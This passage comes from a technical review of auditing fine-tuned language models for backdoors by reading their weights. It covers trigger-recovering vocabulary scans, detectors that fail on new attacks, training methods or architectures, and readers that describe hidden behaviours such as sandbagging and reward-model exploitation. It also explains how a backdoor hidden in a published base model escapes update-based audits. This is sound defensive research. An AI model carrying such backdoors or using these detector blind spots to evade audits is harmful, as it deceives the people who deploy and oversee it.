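3. Subtract the average that clean fine-tunes give for the same token, and divide by their standard deviation.
4. Take the token's highest score in the early layers, and return the top token that consists of at least three letters.

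The audited model never runs. Step 3 is necessary because different fine-tunes of the same base tend to amplify the same directions. The raw scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Suppose a common token has a raw score of 6 and the trigger token has a raw score of 3. In clean models, the common token averages 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and the trigger averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The common token ranks first on raw scores, but its standardised score is only 1, while the trigger's is 10.

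Khilar planted backdoors that make a model agree with a user's wrong answer. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It returned a piece of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, two small language models. This is more useful than a flag because an auditor can test the model on likely phrases containing the returned word.

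The training data included decoys, which are similar prefixes with honest answers, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:". A method that responded to any unusual prefix would sometimes have returned a word found only in a decoy. But "Quartz" and "ledger" have the advantage of repetition, because each appears in the trigger and two decoys, while the other prefix words appear in only one prefix. Khilar also recovered triggers using clean models trained on an unrelated task, but that comparison does not remove this advantage.

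Like Lelle's statistic, this one can outlast the backdoor. In one model, retraining on clean data had destroyed the backdoor, but the trigger still ranked first. In another test, Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their base values, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The method therefore finds a trace left by learning the trigger, but not the mechanism that makes the backdoor work.

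The training recipe can cause false alarms here too. When Khilar used the highest score to flag whole models, two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate exceeded the threshold. Rescaling each update to a typical clean size removed both false alarms, and the method still detected every backdoored model in that test. The targets had at most about 500 million parameters, every backdoor had the same effect, and the trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples. Lelle's signal faded between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, so success at this size is weak evidence about larger models.

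### What the base model already does

An update contains only what changed, so none of these methods can find a behaviour that was already in the base model. Suppose an attacker plants the Beech trial backdoor in a base model, and an honest company then fine-tunes that model to write better documentation. The company's model has weights W + Δ, and subtracting W leaves Δ, the change that improved the documentation. The redirect from .test to .invalid is in W and still works, but even a perfect reader of Δ would correctly classify the update as clean.

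Lelle assumes that an attacker can't change the base model, because anyone can verify its hash, a fingerprint of the file. A matching hash proves that the auditor has the same file as everyone else, but the published file may contain a backdoor. Souly and colleagues' results on poisoned pre-training data make this a realistic worry.

An attacker could also publish a backdoored model as a new "base" and release a harmless adapter for it under another name. An auditor can counter this by subtracting an earlier ancestor they trust, so that the difference includes every later change. This doesn't work if the backdoor dates from pre-training, because there is no earlier trained model to subtract. Estimating the base by averaging many of its fine-tunes, as Shin and colleagues did, doesn't help either, because the average keeps any backdoor that all the fine-tunes inherited.

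## When the attack, the training method or the architecture changes

The best detectors in the previous section made almost no mistakes on adapters produced the same way as their training examples. An auditor can't count on that similarity, because the supplier chooses the trigger, the training recipe and the base model. The fourth premise is that what a weight-reading network learned from its training examples carries over to models unlike them.

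The *attack* changes when the trigger, or the behaviour it sets off, is new to the detector. The *training method* changes when the supplier alters the weights by another procedure, such as a different variant of LoRA. The *architecture* changes when the audited model has a new shape, belongs to a new model family or computes in a new way. In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) treat each combination of these conditions as a task τ, with its own distribution P_τ of pairs (Δ, y), where Δ is an update and y labels it as clean or backdoored. The detector trains on some tasks and must then classify updates from a task it was not trained on. It can succeed only if backdoors leave a similar mark on updates from the training tasks and the new one.

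### A new attack

Pitzalis and colleagues built a detector that uses more detail than a few statistics per matrix but far less than the full updates PEFTGuard reads. For each attention head, it computes the singular values of the head's slice of the query update, of its slice of the value update and of the sum of the two. It summarises them in 16 numbers: the eight largest singular values, three measures of overall size and five measures of shape. One of the shape measures is the *stable rank*, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. The example update in the previous section has singular values 4 and 2, so its stable rank is 20/16 = 1.25. An update with only one direction has a stable rank of 1.

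Llama-2-7B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, so 49,152 numbers represent an adapter, compared with 1.07 billion in PEFTGuard. A logistic regression then classifies the adapter.

The test used PADBench adapters that sort news articles by topic. The table shows AUROC for each pairing of training and test triggers.

| Trigger in training | Tested on a whole sentence | Tested on rare words | Tested on a grammatical pattern | Tested on biblical style |
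|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | 0.999 | 0.829 | 0.917 | 0.882 |
| Rare words | 0.903 | 0.998 | 0.776 | 0.894 |
| Grammatical pattern | 0.880 | 0.601 | 1.000 | 0.959 |
| Biblical style | 0.952 | 0.872 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| The three other triggers together | 0.949 | 0.926 | 0.910 | 0.989 |

The detector was almost perfect on triggers it had trained on. Its average score fell to 0.87 on new triggers, and the result depended heavily on which trigger it had trained on. Training on biblical style prepared it well for grammatical patterns, but training on grammatical patterns helped little with rare words. Training on three triggers at once raised the average on the fourth to 0.94. That is no better than picking the best single training trigger for each test, but an auditor cannot know which one that is.

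PEFTGuard averaged 0.82 on new triggers after training on one trigger. After training on three, it averaged 0.84, although Pitzalis and colleagues stopped the training after 24 hours, before it had finished three passes through the data. The spectral detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues averaged 0.48. This average is weak evidence of how the detector handles new attacks, because it also scored between 0.41 and 0.64 on three of the triggers it had trained on. The detector was designed for all four attention matrices, and PADBench includes only two.

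These tests changed little besides the trigger. The adapters share a dataset, a target answer and much of their training recipe, so 0.87 probably overstates performance on a real unknown attack. A harder test held out PADBench's "Alpaca" adapters, whose backdoor produces toxic text. The detector scored only 0.635, even though its training set covered four datasets and included another toxic-text attack built from related data. It scored 1.000 when the training set included similar Alpaca adapters.

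Pitzalis and colleagues also found that the classifier relied mainly on concentration and kurtosis to detect the rare-word attack, and on a different mix of statistics for other attacks. This fits the uneven results in the table, since a classifier trained on one attack learns the mix that detects that attack. Kabra and colleagues report a similar failure in tiny transformers, where detection using hand-made statistics collapsed when the backdoor took another route through the network.

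None of these scores comes with a usable threshold. Pitzalis and colleagues calculated accuracy by setting the threshold using the true number of backdoored adapters in the test set, which an auditor would not know.

### A new training method

Changing the rank of the adapters made little difference. Pitzalis and colleagues left one rank at a time out of training, and the detector scored at least 0.98 on every omitted rank up to 1,024 and 0.96 on rank 2,048. Most LoRA variants were no harder. The detector scored at least 0.992 on ordinary LoRA, DoRA, LoRA+ and QLoRA when each was left out in turn.

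The score on AdaLoRA was 0.263, a reversal like PEFTGuard's on the same variant. But a detector trained with some AdaLoRA adapters scored 1.000 on other AdaLoRA adapters. The backdoor clearly changes these adapters in a detectable way, but in the opposite direction from the change the first detector learned.

Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, found an even sharper reversal. The study made adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in three main ways:

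- Ten healthy adapters learned good answers through ordinary supervised fine-tuning.
- Fourteen came from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two answers. Paul reversed the preferences, so that the model learned to favour the harmful answer or the unhelpful one.
- Ten came from activation steering. Paul measured a contrast in the model's internal activations and wrote it straight into the adapter's matrices, with no training.

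A classifier that used the updates' singular values and directions separated healthy adapters from both DPO groups without error. It also separated the two DPO groups from each other without error, though that test had only five adapters. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how often the 24 healthy and DPO adapters complied with harmful requests. When Paul applied a classifier trained on healthy and DPO adapters to the steered ones, the AUROC was 0.00.

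A score of zero may look impossible to reach by failing, since guessing gives 0.5. To put every pair of a tampered and a clean model in the wrong order, a detector has to respond to something that really does separate the groups, in the wrong direction. Suppose a detector uses the stable rank as its suspicion score, because tampered models in its training set had high values:

| | Clean models | Tampered models | Pairs in the right order | AUROC |
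|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar method | 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 | 2.8, 3.0, 3.2 | 9 of 9 | 1.00 |
| New method | 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 | 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 0 of 9 | 0.00 |

Reversing the score would make the detector perfect on the new method, but the auditor would need labelled examples of that method to know this. Without them, an auditor using a threshold of 2.5 passes every tampered model as clean.

Paul's explanation is close to this example. Gradient training builds up an update over many steps and spreads it across many directions, while steering inserts effectively a single direction.

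The 0.00 is weaker evidence than it appears. Paul describes it as every steered adapter scoring below every DPO adapter, which doesn't show how the steered adapters compare with healthy ones. The steered adapters also produced incoherent text at every strength, so a single prompt would have exposed them. Because all the healthy adapters came from supervised fine-tuning, the classifier may have learned to recognise DPO rather than the harm. A set of DPO adapters trained with normal preferences would have tested this. The AdaLoRA failures are better evidence because they involve working backdoors and two quite different detectors.

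### A new shape or a new starting point

An unfamiliar architecture may differ from the reader's training examples only in width or depth. It may come from another model family, with its own pre-training, vocabulary and layout. Or it may be another kind of network, with layers that don't appear in the training examples. A graph metanetwork accepts all of these, because a program can convert each one into a graph and the metanetwork applies the same small networks at every node. But those small networks learned from the training examples how to process weights, and there is no guarantee that what they learned will work on a new graph.

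The vision-transformer zoo of Kalogeropoulos and colleagues separates some of these cases, though its readers predicted accuracy rather than detecting backdoors. The readers were trained on 53 transformer shapes with at most 48.4 million parameters. On six unseen shapes within that size range, the best hierarchical reader's predictions had a rank agreement of 0.863 with the true accuracies, compared with 0.795 for layer statistics and 0.577 for the flat metanetwork.

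The next table gives results from harder tests. The first three rows use the three-level version of the hierarchical reader, which scored slightly lower than the best one. The last two rows come from a separate zoo in which every network has the same shape but starts from one of five pre-trained models.

| Test networks | Hierarchical | Flat | Layer statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen shapes, familiar sizes | 0.849 | 0.577 | 0.795 |
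| Unseen shapes, up to 1.5 times the largest in training | 0.324 | 0.223 | 0.481 |
| All unseen larger shapes, up to 86 million parameters | 0.207 | 0.079 | 0.445 |
| Same shape, familiar pre-trained models | 0.885 | 0.821 | 0.855 |
| Same shape, unseen pre-trained model | 0.203 | 0.109 | 0.003 |

The hierarchical reader worked on network shapes between those it was trained on, but not on shapes far outside that range. The larger networks were a severe test because most of them were also more accurate than any network in the ordinary test sets. Layer statistics gave the best ranking of these networks, but the accuracies they predicted were so far off that guessing the average would have been better. An auditor who relies on a fixed threshold would have the same problem, even if the ranking stayed accurate.

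The last row matters more for language models. These networks had the same layout as the training examples, yet every reader nearly failed. Even on familiar pre-trained models, part of the score came from recognising the starting point. Layer statistics scored 0.855 across all the test networks, but only 0.600 on average when Kalogeropoulos and colleagues compared networks with the same starting point. On one of the four familiar starting points, layer statistics ranked the networks slightly worse than chance (−0.092), while the hierarchical reader scored 0.777.

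The unseen shapes in the first row had no such disadvantage. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues cut them all from the same eight pre-trained models, and the reader had been trained on other shapes from those models. The 0.863 therefore measures transfer to new widths and depths when the weights come from the same models. Nobody has run the matching backdoor test, since the backdoored networks in this study were all ResNet-18.

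### A new model family

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* describes in the most detail what changes between families. Lelle used the same poisoned data, trigger and recipe on three language models. The table compares statistics based on the norms of the adapter's updates. The growth figures show how much poisoning increased the norm of each matrix's update, on average.

| | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
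|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the spread of the norms | 1.000 | 0.645 | 0.556 |
| AUROC of the average norm | 0.983 | 0.684 | 1.000 |
| Growth of the gate updates | 2.9% | 1.7% | 4.1% |
| Growth of the up updates | 2.6% | 3.6% | 2.8% |
| Growth of the down updates | 1.9% | 0.4% | −1.2% |

The statistic that worked perfectly on the small Qwen model was close to useless on Llama, where the average norm did better. The Llama result comes from only three clean and three poisoned adapters, so any one statistic had a 1 in 20 chance of ranking all six correctly by luck, and Lelle examined many statistics. The evidence that the original statistic failed on both other models is stronger.

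The scale of the weights also changed. The spread of the norms in clean adapters was about 40% lower on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen than on the smaller one, even after correcting for matrix size, so a threshold set on the small model cannot be used on the large one. Lelle suggests that the larger model needs less adjustment because it is already closer to being able to do the task.

The matrix that shows the clearest change may not be the one that causes the hidden behaviour. On the small Qwen model, the gate updates grew most, but when Lelle replaced a poisoned model's internal activations with those of a clean one, the down matrices mattered most. Replacing their output in a window of middle-to-late layers cut the trigger's success rate from 73% to 3%. Although this test compared only one pair of adapters, it shows how a detector can rely on a side effect of training that another model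 may not share.

The backdoor also differed between models. The trigger was "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" (RFCs are a series of internet standards). Qwen 1.5B learned to respond to "RFC", so almost any RFC reference set off the backdoor. On Llama, the two adapters with a strong backdoor responded to "per" at the start of the prompt. The attack succeeded 84–90% of the time with prefixes that began with those letters and 6–10% of the time with others. The nonsense phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" worked nearly as well as the real trigger, because Llama's tokeniser gives both phrases the same first token.

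Lelle suggests that these differences are linked. A narrow trigger like "RFC" may need large changes in a few matrices, which increases the spread of the norms, while a broad one like "per" may raise all the norms slightly. The evidence is thin, but if this is right, a reader would have to recognise different backdoors in different families even when the attacker did the same thing.

A detector can score well on several model families without having been tested for transfer. Pitzalis and colleagues report an AUROC of at least 0.99 on five base models, including Flan-T5-XL and RoBERTa, but each test used adapters of a type that the detector had seen in training. Their detector also can't be applied directly to a model with a different number of layers or heads, because the list of numbers it takes as input would have a different length. In TrojAI, some techniques worked on images but failed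 on text, which gives little reason to expect better transfer here.

### One symmetric network for several language models

In *TeleLoRA*, Lin, Acharya and colleagues (2025) trained a single symmetric network across eight language models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Phi families. The network is designed to remove backdoors, not detect them. For a layer that computes Wx + b, it takes a sample of the layer's inputs, X, and produces two thin matrices, U and V. The repaired layer computes W(I + VᵀU)x + b. The network has a separate module for each type of matrix. Each module gives matching results when the neurons are reordered and works at any width, so the same module can be used for every query matrix in every model. Each layer is repaired independently, so the system could be trained on models of up to 8 billion parameters with 24 GB of GPU memory.

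The test used 21 hidden models from TrojAI, with undisclosed architectures and triggers. Repairs were scored on fidelity, which is the fraction by which a repair cuts the attack's success multiplied by the fraction of the model's general-knowledge score that survives. *TeleLoRA* scored 0.51, compared with 0.45 for fine-tuning each hidden model on all the training examples and 0.52 for another team's method.

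A symmetric network can run on real language models from several families, and it may transfer something useful between them. The evidence for this transfer is the gap of 0.06 over plain fine-tuning, but the architectures are secret, so it's unclear how many of the 21 models came from a new family. Lin and colleagues also avoided the hardest part of weight reading, because their network uses activations, which requires running the model, and doesn't have to classify models as backdoored or clean.

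### When the same matrix does a different job

Some differences between language models, such as position encoding, change what a matrix does even if its name stays the same. With rotary encoding, the effect of a change to a head's query matrix depends on which row is changed. A reader trained on the vision transformers of Kalogeropoulos and colleagues did not need to learn to distinguish those rows.

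In some models, several query heads share one value head. If a model has 32 query heads of width 128 but only 8 value heads, its value matrix has 1,024 rows instead of 4,096, and a change to one value head affects four query heads. PEFTGuard can't stack the query and value updates of such a model because their shapes differ. Pitzalis and colleagues add the two updates only where the dimensions are compatible, so their detector would lose some of its features.

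Vocabularies differ as well. Row 5,000 of the embedding matrix represents different tokens in Llama and Qwen, and a word that is a single token in one model may be several in the other. The tokeniser can also affect which inputs trigger a backdoor, as the "per" backdoor shows.

A *mixture-of-experts* model has many MLPs in each layer, called experts, and a small router matrix that sends each token to a few of them. Swapping two experts along with their rows in the router leaves the model's output unchanged, a symmetry that an ordinary transformer lacks. A backdoor could sit in one expert, or in the router, and leave the rest of the layer untouched. With 64 equally large experts, a change to one of them would move the layer's average by only a sixty-fourth of that change. *State-space* models replace attention with a running summary that they update at each token. They have no query or key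 matrices, so a reader that learned to use those matrices would have no input, and *TeleLoRA* would need new modules.

None of the studies described so far reports a test of a weight reader on a mixture-of-experts or state-space language model, so the fourth premise has no support for these architectures. For a new family of ordinary transformers, the evidence is mostly against it. The premise holds best for new triggers, adapter ranks and network shapes that fall within the range of the training examples.

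### What an auditor can do about a new model

The most direct remedy is to recalibrate the detector for each base model. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used 500 training adapters per family. At that rate, covering the five adapter methods in PADBench would take 2,500 adapters for every new base model, and varying the learning rate or the attack would take more. Some training settings are easy to match, such as an adapter's rank, which is listed in its configuration file, but a supplier who merges the adapter into the model doesn't provide that file.

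Calibration can also fail. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, where the random seed mattered more than the poisoning, calibrating on more clean adapters would only raise Lelle's threshold. Lelle proposes combining several norms, or comparing each adapter with clean ones from the same base, but has not tested either idea.

Varied training sets reduce the need to guess what the supplier did, and compact features make them practical to use. Pitzalis and colleagues prepared and trained their detector in 31 minutes. The features they extract from 850 training adapters take up 164 MiB, while PEFTGuard's input for the same adapters would need about 3.3 TiB of memory. However, as AdaLoRA shows, a varied training set mainly protects against what it includes. Variety may also weaken detection of individual attacks. A detector trained on one toxic-text attack scored 0.9999 at rank 256 after seeing only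 other ranks. When trained on the whole mixed collection, it scored 0.887 on the same attack at that rank.

An auditor can also work without backdoored examples by fine-tuning the base model on clean data several times and flagging any update that differs too much from the results. This avoids the reversal problem if the detector measures distance in both directions. In the stable-rank example, the clean models are within 0.2 of their average of 2.0, and the tampered models are at least 0.8 away from it under either method. But a clean adapter made by an unfamiliar method could be just as far away, so the clean references have to cover the methods that honest suppliers use.

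The auditor also needs many clean reference models. If the auditor sets the threshold at the highest clean score, as Lelle did, a false positive rate of 1% requires 99 references. For adapters, that means 99 short training runs per base model. For a model that a supplier trained from scratch, the auditor would have to repeat the pre-training to get even one reference.

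## Readers that answer in words

When a detector flags an update, the auditor learns that the update resembles the bad examples the detector trained on, but not what it does, so the auditor cannot check it against a brief. A description such as "replaces .test with .invalid when the request mentions the Beech trial" allows that check. The auditor can also test the description with a handful of prompts, so a wrong description wastes only those prompts.

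A language model that has to describe what a model learned in fine-tuning will nearly always name some behaviour, so its false alarms are invented behaviours. Grading these descriptions is also less exact, because a judge, usually another language model, has to decide whether each one matches the planted behaviour.

### Making a model describe its own update

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, introduced Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT). They fine-tune one base model many times, each time in a known way, and then train a single extra adapter that makes any of these fine-tunes describe its own change. If a layer has base matrix W, the update of fine-tune i is Δ_i and the extra adapter contributes D, the layer computes

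(W + Δ_i + D)x = Wx + Δ_i x + Dx.

Training changes only D. The loss over n fine-tunes is

L(D) = −(1/n) Σ_i Σ_t log P_i(y_i,t | q_i, y_i,<t),

where q_i is a question about fine-tune i, y_i,t is token t of the correct answer, y_i,<t is the part of the answer before it, and P_i is the probability from fine-tune i with D added. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8, it adds 0.69 + 0.22 = 0.92 to the sum.

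Labels are easy to get because Goel and colleagues choose the answer first, then build a model to match it. For their main test, they had a language model answer ordinary questions as a fan of some topic, such as basketball. They fine-tuned models to answer like this only after a prefix such as "Your SEP code is 432". This gave 4,760 rank-1 adapters, each with its own topic and a random three-digit code. They trained D on 4,660 of them and tested it on the other 100, always with the question "What topic were you trained on?"

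A judge scored the answers from 1 to 5. On Qwen3-4B, DIT averaged 4.76 without receiving the trigger. Asking the fine-tuned model the question without D scored 1.21, and guessing the topic from its replies to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. DIT still scored 4.66 when the trigger was an invisible character, a type it had not trained on. It also worked on higher-rank adapters and on full fine-tunes, though it scored lower on full fine-tunes of Qwen3-4B.

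The adapter could not find the triggers. Goel and colleagues trained another to report the three digits in the trigger, but it got none of 100 right on any of five models. They suggest that a model can reveal a behaviour by producing a version of it, but that naming the trigger requires working backwards through whatever detects it, like reversing a password hash. For the Beech trial backdoor, an auditor would learn that the model redirects web requests but not which phrase triggers this.

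DIT also learned a narrow skill. Goel and colleagues trained a second set of models on invented news stories, with the shared headline as the correct answer. On these models, an adapter trained for the headline task scored 4.22, but the adapter trained on hidden topics scored only 1.25. Every model in the topic test had a hidden topic, so the topic adapter never had to learn to answer "nothing".

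DIT runs the audited model, so it is not strictly a weight reader. Running the model removes the ambiguity of an adapter's factors, because the layer computes BAx, which is the same for every pair of factors with the same product. DIT is still sensitive to neuron order, although *WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) describes this kind of reader as naturally invariant to permutations because it preserves the model's structure. D follows the neuron order of the base, so if a supplier shuffles the hidden neurons of an MLP, D's changes apply to the wrong neurons unless the auditor first undoes the shuffle.

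### More behaviours and larger models

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended DIT to Llama 3.3 70B and a much wider range of behaviours. They built 682 models in eight categories, including backdoors, odd habits, harmful role-play and *sandbagging* (deliberately underperforming). To discourage the adapter from reporting made-up behaviours, they also added a round of DPO, in which a judge scores the adapter's reports from 1 to 10 and the adapter learns to prefer the accurate ones.

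On AuditBench, the adapter was tested as a tool for an investigator, a language model that questions the target and then makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The guesses included the correct behaviour 59% of the time with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. The adapter is worse at finding the reason behind a behaviour than at finding the behaviour itself. One test model had learned habits that exploit the biases of a reward model (a program that scores answers during training). The adapter identified 16 of 52 habits, but its answers never included the goal they served.

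Accuracy on new behaviours from the training categories rose from 37.7% with a 0.6-billion-parameter model to 77.3% with a 14-billion-parameter one. Training on seven categories instead of one raised this accuracy from 20.5% to 64.4% on the 14-billion-parameter model. On AuditBench, the share of correct answers rose from 1.9% to 10.0% with five categories and then levelled off.

This method runs the whole model, so it can also find behaviours that were already in the base, which no reader of the update can do. Shenoy and colleagues tested this by planting an AuditBench behaviour in the base before training the adapter. In two such tests, the adapter described the behaviour in 8% and 10% of its answers, compared with 0% for the model without it. When they planted the same behaviours afterwards, the figures were 22% and 26%.

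False reports are common. When Shenoy and colleagues applied an adapter to the original base model, many of its answers described behaviours from the training set. Sandbagging was mentioned in 33.0% of answers about two sandbagging models from an earlier study, but also in 15.8% of answers about AuditBench models that do not sandbag. Adding harmless role-play models to the training set lowered the average share of correct answers on one group of AuditBench models from 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that many harmless examples make the adapter less likely to predict harm. If so, part of the AuditBench score comes from a tendency to predict harm, which helps because every model in that collection has a planted behaviour.

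Boëlle and colleagues found another weakness in a reader of this type, which had practically memorised its 520 training models after about 300 steps. To create new examples without more fine-tuning, they average the weights of two fine-tuned models and train the reader to describe both behaviours. On a Qwen3-14B version of AuditBench, this raised the share of correct answers by 4.7 percentage points, to about 20%. In a separate test on ordinary language tasks, adding random noise to the weights did not help.

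### Turning an adapter into tokens

The readers in *LoRAcles* never run the audited model. Each reader is a copy of the base model with its own trained adapter, and it receives the audited update as part of its prompt. The model card *LoRAcle*, for a reader of Qwen3-Coder-30B, gives the conversion. The query, key, value, gate and up matrices take their input from the vectors that pass between layers. For each of them, the program computes

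G = Aᵀ(BᵀB)A = (BA)ᵀ(BA).

The output and down matrices write to those vectors, so for them it computes

G = B(AAᵀ)Bᵀ = (BA)(BA)ᵀ.

It then takes the 16 strongest eigenvectors of each G, which are the main singular directions of the update on the side that faces the shared vectors. For the small adapter used earlier, BA has rows (3, 1, 0), (1, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 0), so the first formula gives a G with rows (10, 6, 0), (6, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 0). Its non-zero eigenvalues are 16 and 4, the squares of BA's singular values, and the corresponding directions are (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0.71, −0.71, 0).

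With 16 directions for each of 7 types of matrix in each of 48 layers, an update becomes 5,376 tokens. The prompt contains a placeholder for each token, then a question in ordinary text. Early in the network, the program replaces the vector h at each placeholder with h + ‖h‖v, where v is the corresponding direction scaled to length one.

G depends only on the product BA, so the ambiguity of the factors disappears. But reversing the sign of B also leaves every G unchanged, so an adapter and its exact opposite produce the same tokens. Putterman and colleagues had objected to singular values for the same reason. Scaling every direction to length one also removes the singular values, leaving only their order. Losing this information may do little harm when the question is about a topic, but the tokens do not directly show whether an update encourages or suppresses a behaviour.

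Qwen3-Coder is a mixture-of-experts model with 128 experts in each layer, an architecture not covered by the tests in earlier sections. The program sums all the experts' G matrices, so their order doesn't matter, but the reader cannot identify which expert changed. Averaging the experts' updates first would weaken the signal about a hundredfold, because the updates largely cancel.

*LoRAcles* calls its training self-supervised because the questions and answers come from the web documents that each training adapter learned. Nobody has to invent a behaviour for each adapter, which made it possible to train on up to 100,000 of them.

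### Does the reader use the weights?

A reader can give a fluent, correct answer without relying on the adapter's tokens, so a good control is to give it another adapter's tokens. The Qwen3-Coder reader passes this test. On 181 new adapters, its loss per answer token was 1.80 with the right tokens, 2.49 with random ones and 2.68 with another adapter's. The reported gap of 0.87 between right and wrong adapters means the right adapter's tokens made each answer token about 2.4 times as likely as the wrong adapter's did, on a geometric average.

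Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026), in *From LoRA to Language*, show that a score can mislead without this control. They tried to recover *skill documents* (written instructions for a language model) from adapters that encode them. One of their readers used a learned encoder to turn the full adapter into a prompt for a language model. It recovered 22.7% of the instructions with the right adapter and 22.5% with the wrong one, so it was writing plausible instructions while barely using the weights. The adapter contributed about one bit of information to a 1,000-token document.

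Another encoder picked the correct document out of 237 for all 37 test adapters, so the information was in the weights. The hard part was turning the weights into a form a language model could use. *LoRAcles* may do better because its tokens are directions in the base model's vector space, so the reader does not have to learn a new representation. This is only a guess, because the tasks differ so much.

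A writer that ran the adapter recovered 39% to 44% of the instructions when the adapters came from a system trained to store documents, but 1% to 2% when they had learned only to behave as the document instructs. Text an adapter has memorised is evidently much easier to recover than a rule that shows only in its behaviour, which is a reason for caution about readers trained on adapters that learned documents.

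### What LoRAcles find and miss

*LoRAcles* reports the best results to date on AuditBench. Some of the project's readers are on Hugging Face under the account ceselder, with model cards that also record failures. The next table covers readers for Qwen3-14B from three of these cards: *Dynamic-rank LoRAcle (v2, rslora)*, *LoRAcle KL-distill N=11k* and *blessed_run_2* (2026). In the first results column, a model counts as solved if at least one of the reader's several answers names the hidden behaviour.

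| Reader | AuditBench models solved | Share of answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters of varying rank, first version | 0% | – |
| Adapters of varying rank, second version | 48.2% | 13.1% |
| 11,000 persona adapters, ordinary training | 52.3% | – |
| 11,000 persona adapters, distillation | 72.8% | – |
| With reinforcement learning | 78.6% | 56.0% |

The second version gave six answers per model. If each had an independent 13.1% chance of being right, at least one would be right 57% of the time, so occasional good guesses would be enough to produce a score of 48.2%. An auditor would have to test all six answers, most of which would be wrong. Reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a judge marks as correct, made a bigger difference to the share of correct answers.

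The persona adapters imitate invented characters. In ordinary training, they learned to copy the words of a model playing the character, and in distillation they learned to match the probabilities the model gave its 20 most likely next tokens. The 20-point improvement therefore came from better examples, not from a new way of reading weights.

These scores call for some caution. According to ceselder, loosely worded descriptions of the correct answers inflate results by a factor of 1.3 to 2.5. The reader trained with reinforcement learning has a reported score of 78.6%, which would be 44 of 56 models, but the breakdown by type of model adds up to 31, and the card does not explain the difference. The 78.6% is also not comparable with the 59% of Shenoy and colleagues, who used a larger base model, an investigator and ten guesses.

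*LoRAcles* also claims the first non-trivial success at describing *semantic triggers*, which are kinds of request, such as asking for help with spelling, rather than fixed strings. The reader trained with reinforcement learning described the trigger at least once for 12 of 20 new backdoors, and in 30% of its answers. After five more rounds of training, it did so for only 7 of 20. In the experiment reported in *loracle-ablation-N2500-loras*, increasing the number of training adapters from 2,500 to 25,000 raised the share of AuditBench models solved from 14.3% to 30.4%, but the number of triggers found fell from 8 to 3 of 20. Results on 20 backdoors are noisy, but they show no sign that more data of this kind solves the problem.

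The Beech trial phrase is an arbitrary string, more like the digits that DIT never recovered. Khilar's vocabulary scan of two small models is still the better evidence that a program can read such a trigger from weights.

ceselder reports that every reader tested from that family of recipes missed emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data makes a model behave badly in general. *LoRAcles* did detect subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's apparently unrelated output.

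*LoRAcles* acknowledges that its readers are prone to hallucination and bring out only the most salient changes. The second problem may arise partly because the readers receive a limited number of directions from each matrix of an update. The varying-rank reader solved 8.9% of AuditBench models when it received only the strongest direction of each matrix, compared with 35.7% for 16 directions and 42.9% for 48, so the weaker directions carry useful information. Keeping 16 directions preserves all of a rank-16 adapter, but a full fine-tune may have thousands per matrix. The readers can describe some behaviours of full fine-tunes, but they might not receive the directions that encode a small backdoor inside a large benign update.

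Another weakness is that the Qwen3-Coder reader may attach a fact to the wrong name, even though it usually gets the subject right. An auditor investigating the Beech trial backdoor needs the correct names, because the attack replaces one host name with another.

### Why some versions could not read at all

Two failures were unrelated to the behaviours. In one, the first varying-rank reader scored zero because its answers did not depend on which adapter it received. ceselder blames a scaling factor that made the directions vary 32-fold in size with the adapter's rank, and changing that factor fixed the problem. This explanation may be incomplete, because ceselder writes in the same card that the directions are normalised before they enter the reader, which should remove differences in size.

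The other failure came from a change of architecture. ceselder, in *loracle-olmo3-32b-v3 (injection gain α=2)*, reports that with the standard method, a reader for OLMo-3.1-32B was unaffected by its input. This model does not normalise the vectors that pass between layers before attention uses them. Doubling the strength of the inserted directions raised the gap between right and wrong adapters from about zero to 0.544. Even the working readers are each tied to one base model, because a direction has meaning only in that model's vector space.

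### A language model that reads raw weights

*Weight Oracles* studies a harder case, in which the target network has no base model to compare it with. Kabra and colleagues use one-layer transformers that classify four-token sequences into ten classes as targets, and Qwen 2.5 3B as the reader. A learned linear map turns each row of a weight matrix into a vector the size of the reader's token embeddings, and each vector carries a label for the matrix it came from. The reader does not receive the target's embeddings.

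Kabra and colleagues first tried to teach the reader to calculate what a target would output. It learned to multiply a matrix by a vector, although its accuracy stayed near chance for about 2,000 training steps before jumping to about 92%. Without the matrix labels, it never learned. The next task was to calculate a whole MLP block,

h + W₂ GELU(W₁h),

where GELU is a smooth nonlinear function. Accuracy stopped at 45%. The block adds its result to h, and a classifier that looks only at h and ignores both matrices is right 45.1% of the time. The reader had found this shortcut.

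Kabra and colleagues concluded that the reader could not chain several operations in one pass. They had it do one multiplication at a time, in five passes, and left everything else to ordinary code. This version predicted the outputs of new targets with 99.0% accuracy. The result has no direct use in an audit, because a program can multiply matrices exactly, but it shows that a language model can take in raw weights.

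For auditing, Kabra and colleagues trained a reader to answer 17 fixed questions about a network, such as whether it has dead neurons or how concentrated the singular values of its value matrix are. The roughly 4,400 training networks included normal ones and ones with deliberate defects, such as added noise or enlarged attention weights. Because the researchers built the defects themselves, they could label the networks without making any backdoored examples.

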